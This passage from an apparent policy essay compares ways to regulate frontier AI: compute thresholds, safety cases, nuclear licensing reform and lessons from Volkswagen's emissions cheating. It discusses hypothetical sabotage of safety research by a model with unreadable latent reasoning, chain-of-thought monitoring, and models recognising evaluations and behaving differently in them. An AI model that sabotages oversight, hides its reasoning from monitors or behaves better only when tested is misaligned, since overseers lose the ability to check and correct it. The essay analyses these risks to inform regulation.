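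Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which training one large model brings the whole company under the law. The developer of the test model would be covered if it had ever trained another model using more than 10^26 operations, and its duties would extend to the test model. A new company whose first model was the test model would not be covered.

### Letting officials move the line

A numerical trigger lasts longer if someone can change it quickly. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

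The EU's rebuttable presumption also helps correct errors. The test model's developer could argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its own test results would contradict that claim. If the model had been trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP instead, the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including test results, the size of the training dataset, the model's inputs and outputs, and its number of users. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model. A developer can ask for a new assessment six months after designation.

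The Commission could also use these powers to lift the extra duties on a model. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, as France and Germany have favoured, the test model would no longer be presumed to have systemic risk. The extra duties would then continue to apply only if officials noticed the model and made a case for designating it.

California's annual review is slower because the legislature must pass a bill before any recommendation takes effect. Ordinary California laws take effect the following January, so even a change recommended in January 2027 would probably not apply before 2028. Legislators can act faster with a two-thirds vote. The developer of the test model would know it had at least a year.

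The FRONTIER Act's July text lets the new regulator raise the thresholds without new legislation, but not lower them. The regulator must review them at least every two years and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". More efficient algorithms would normally justify a lower threshold, but only Congress could set one and so bring the test model within the law. A developer could invest in efficient training knowing that the regulator could not lower the threshold in response.

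Letting officials lower thresholds would also have drawbacks. If they reduced the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 during the test model's training run, the developer would face duties it had not planned for. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by applying changes only to later obligations and giving at least 180 days' notice. Frequent revisions would also give companies more opportunities to lobby, and companies might redesign their products around each new threshold, as Japanese carmakers did when the weight steps moved.

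The SAFE AI Act would instead give officials broad powers with few fixed numbers. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs quotes her as saying the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and respect limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing models. CAISI could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI might decide that the test model's unreadable reasoning did not meet the required level, although the quoted passages do not mention reasoning or architecture.

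The disadvantage is that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as it did from 2018 to 2024, the largest runs would become 8 to 11 times bigger in those 18 months.

### Making the developer argue its case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has used safety cases for nuclear plants for decades. It extended them to offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988. The operator has to identify the hazards of its own installation and show how it controls them, so the regulator does not need a rule for every type of platform.

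For the test model, the argument might proceed as follows.

1. The developer names a harm, such as the model secretly sabotaging the company's own safety research.
2. It claims either that the model is not capable of the sabotage or that the company would stop an attempt in time.
3. It supports the claim with evidence, for example from trials in which evaluators trained the model to attempt sabotage and checked whether the monitors noticed.
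4. An independent reviewer looks for gaps, such as a kind of sabotage that the trials left out.
5. The developer reopens the argument if it changes the model, its tools or the way people use it.

A developer with a conventional reasoning model could rely partly on monitors that read the model's chain of thought. The test model's developer would instead need good interpretability tools, very strict limits on what the model can do, or proof that it lacks the relevant abilities. Unreadable reasoning would therefore raise the cost of compliance, even though the law didn't mention it. The developer could reduce this cost by inventing a better way to inspect the model, which is the kind of innovation a regulator should want to encourage.

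Safety cases can also favour familiar designs for worse reasons. A reviewer who has approved ten transformers will find the eleventh easier to judge than a newer design, even if the newer design is safer. Large companies can also hire more lawyers and submit longer arguments.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An AI company that expects to release its model next month has an even stronger motive to assume the model is safe when it is supposed to prove it. Outside reviewers need the power to reject a safety case,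 because otherwise the developer can publish one without taking it seriously.

The FRONTIER Act usefully requires reviewers to keep up with new technology. In the July text, an organisation applying for a licence to assess very large developers must explain how its methods will keep up, and the regulator must revoke the licence if "evolution of technology" makes those methods obsolete. An assessor that relied on reading chains of thought could therefore lose its licence once important models stopped producing useful ones. The provision would not help with the test model itself while that model remained below the compute threshold.

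A legal duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against harm, also leaves the design to the developer. But a court usually judges those precautions after something has gone wrong. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to combine such a duty with a power to block unsafe models. Their September draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

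### Seven years to write a new reactor rule

American nuclear regulation shows how long it can take to move from a rule based on one design to a more general one. In its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that it developed its earlier licensing requirements mainly for reactors cooled with ordinary water. One of these requirements limits how hot the zirconium-alloy tubes around uranium oxide fuel pellets may become in an accident. Some molten-salt reactors have no pellets or tubes because the fuel is dissolved in the liquid salt.

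The old rules did not ban other designs. A gas-cooled reactor, Fort St. Vrain, ran in Colorado in the 1980s, and in 2023 the commission approved construction of Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt. But developers of such reactors had to work out which requirements applied and ask for exemptions from others, which probably added cost and uncertainty. It is hard to tell how much this helped light-water reactors become dominant, because the US Navy had already developed that technology and manufacturers knew how to build it.

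In 2019 Congress ordered a new licensing framework that would work for any reactor technology, as Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains. The framework, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. It makes more use of risk analysis and required results, and doesn't assume a light-water design. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the two older licensing routes remain in place. A company with a conventional reactor can keep using a process it knows, while one with an unusual design can choose Part 53, which is more flexible.

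The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says Part 53 could make licensing much faster and cheaper, but it is too early to know whether it has. Flexible rules require the developer to analyse risks and the agency to judge the analysis, which may take longer than checking a familiar design against a list.

AI regulators could copy the choice of routes by letting a developer either keep its model's reasoning readable and follow a standard procedure, or use another architecture and submit a full safety case. The test model's developer would have to take the second route. Regulators could not copy the schedule, because training compute would increase more than 16,000-fold in seven years at the growth rate of 2018 to 2024. The nuclear commission could also work slowly because nobody may build a commercial reactor without its permission, whereas a company can release the test model in the United States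 while officials are still writing the rule.

### Volkswagen and the test that a product can recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the American emissions standard in the laboratory but exceeded its limit on the road. The standard limited nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, without specifying how an engine should work. To test a car, technicians placed its wheels on rollers and drove it through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from information such as speed, steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running, and turned the emissions controls fully on. In ordinary driving it reduced them, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

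Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on real roads. The Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and the company eventually admitted installing the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. The European Union has since added road tests to its laboratory tests.

AI evaluators face a similar problem because models can often tell that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of evaluations and of real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models, rated a random test above a random real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, though it may not.

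Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive regulators, so heavy fines should deter other companies from doing the same. But punishing fraud would not prevent a language model from learning to behave better in tests when nobody at the company intended it to. This could happen if, for example, training rewarded good behaviour only in situations that resemble evaluations.

The test model would make the problem worse. Evaluators sometimes learn from a model's chain of thought that it suspects it is being tested. With latent reasoning, that suspicion could remain in the model's internal numbers. Regulators could respond as they did with cars, by checking a sample of what the model does in real use, while protecting users' privacy. This works for frequent problems such as bad advice, but works badly for catastrophes because a regulator cannot wait for several to happen before measuring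 how often they occur.

### The dispute over technology-neutral law

Supporters of technology-neutral law want legislators to regulate a harm regardless of which device causes it. Such laws can last longer and do not favor companies that use an older technology. For example, the phrase "any device or process" in American copyright law helped broadcasters in their case against Aereo, even though nobody had foreseen its system of tiny antennas.

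Critics doubt that neutrality is always an advantage. Paul Ohm, a law professor, argued in 2010 that surveillance laws should sometimes name particular technologies. Legislators then have to debate a new technology before the police gain new powers, whereas a neutral law extends those powers automatically to technologies nobody considered. Applied to AI, this argument supports a specific rule that expires, but it depends on legislators acting in time. Until they act, a gap in an AI safety law may leave people exposed to a dangerous model, rather than protecting them from the state as a gap in a surveillance law does.

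In 2017, Cary Coglianese, another law professor, challenged the usual preference for performance standards. He argued that the case for them was still largely theoretical and that they depend on the regulator's ability to define and measure the result it wants. In earlier work with David Lazer, he suggested that rules about a company's planning and management suit problems where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure. AI safety fits that description well, which helps to explain why legislators chose safety frameworks, although requiring a plan does little good if the plan is poor.

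Neutral wording can also be too vague to enforce. The US Steamboat Act of 1838 required inspectors to ensure that hulls were sound and that boats carried suitable lifesaving equipment, but it didn't define either term. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and standards varied from place to place. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River with about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. A month later Congress passed a much more detailed law that listed permitted boiler materials and required a pressure test. Enforcement remained poor until a single federal inspection service took over in 1871.

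Some AI proposals are almost as vague. The standard in the FRONTIER Act's July text is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One assessor might put the test model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and nobody has enough experience with latent reasoning to settle the disagreement. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that the federal framework it reviewed attached several duties to "severe risk" without defining the term. It adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still unsettled.

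A vague rule also steers design, for reasons unrelated to which architecture is safer. A cautious developer will choose an architecture that officials have already accepted, because it cannot predict how they will judge a new one. A bolder developer will interpret the rule in its own favour.

### Steering on purpose

If regulators know a design is safer, they may do better to require it openly. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress required new oil tankers in American waters to have double hulls, so that a collision could break the outer hull without releasing the cargo. Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011 that double hulls reduced the average size of spills in tanker accidents by 62%. Inspectors could check for the second hull without predicting the next accident, and a shipowner could not gain an advantage over its rivals by leaving it out.

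International rules allowed another design if it protected the sea equally well, but the American law did not. The international approach suits AI better because the safest architecture is much less certain. Lawmakers could make readable reasoning the default for the most capable models and exempt developers that prove another design is equally easy to oversee. For example, the developer of the test model would have to show that monitors using the model's internal numbers caught at least as much sabotage as monitors reading an ordinary model's chain of thought.

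Such an exception is useful only if evaluators can make that comparison reliably. If they cannot, the requirement amounts to a ban on latent reasoning in capable models. That may be acceptable for a few years while interpretability improves, but the requirement should have an expiry date so that legislators have to review the evidence again. American carmakers waited almost nine years for permission to fit adaptive headlamps, under a rule with no expiry date.
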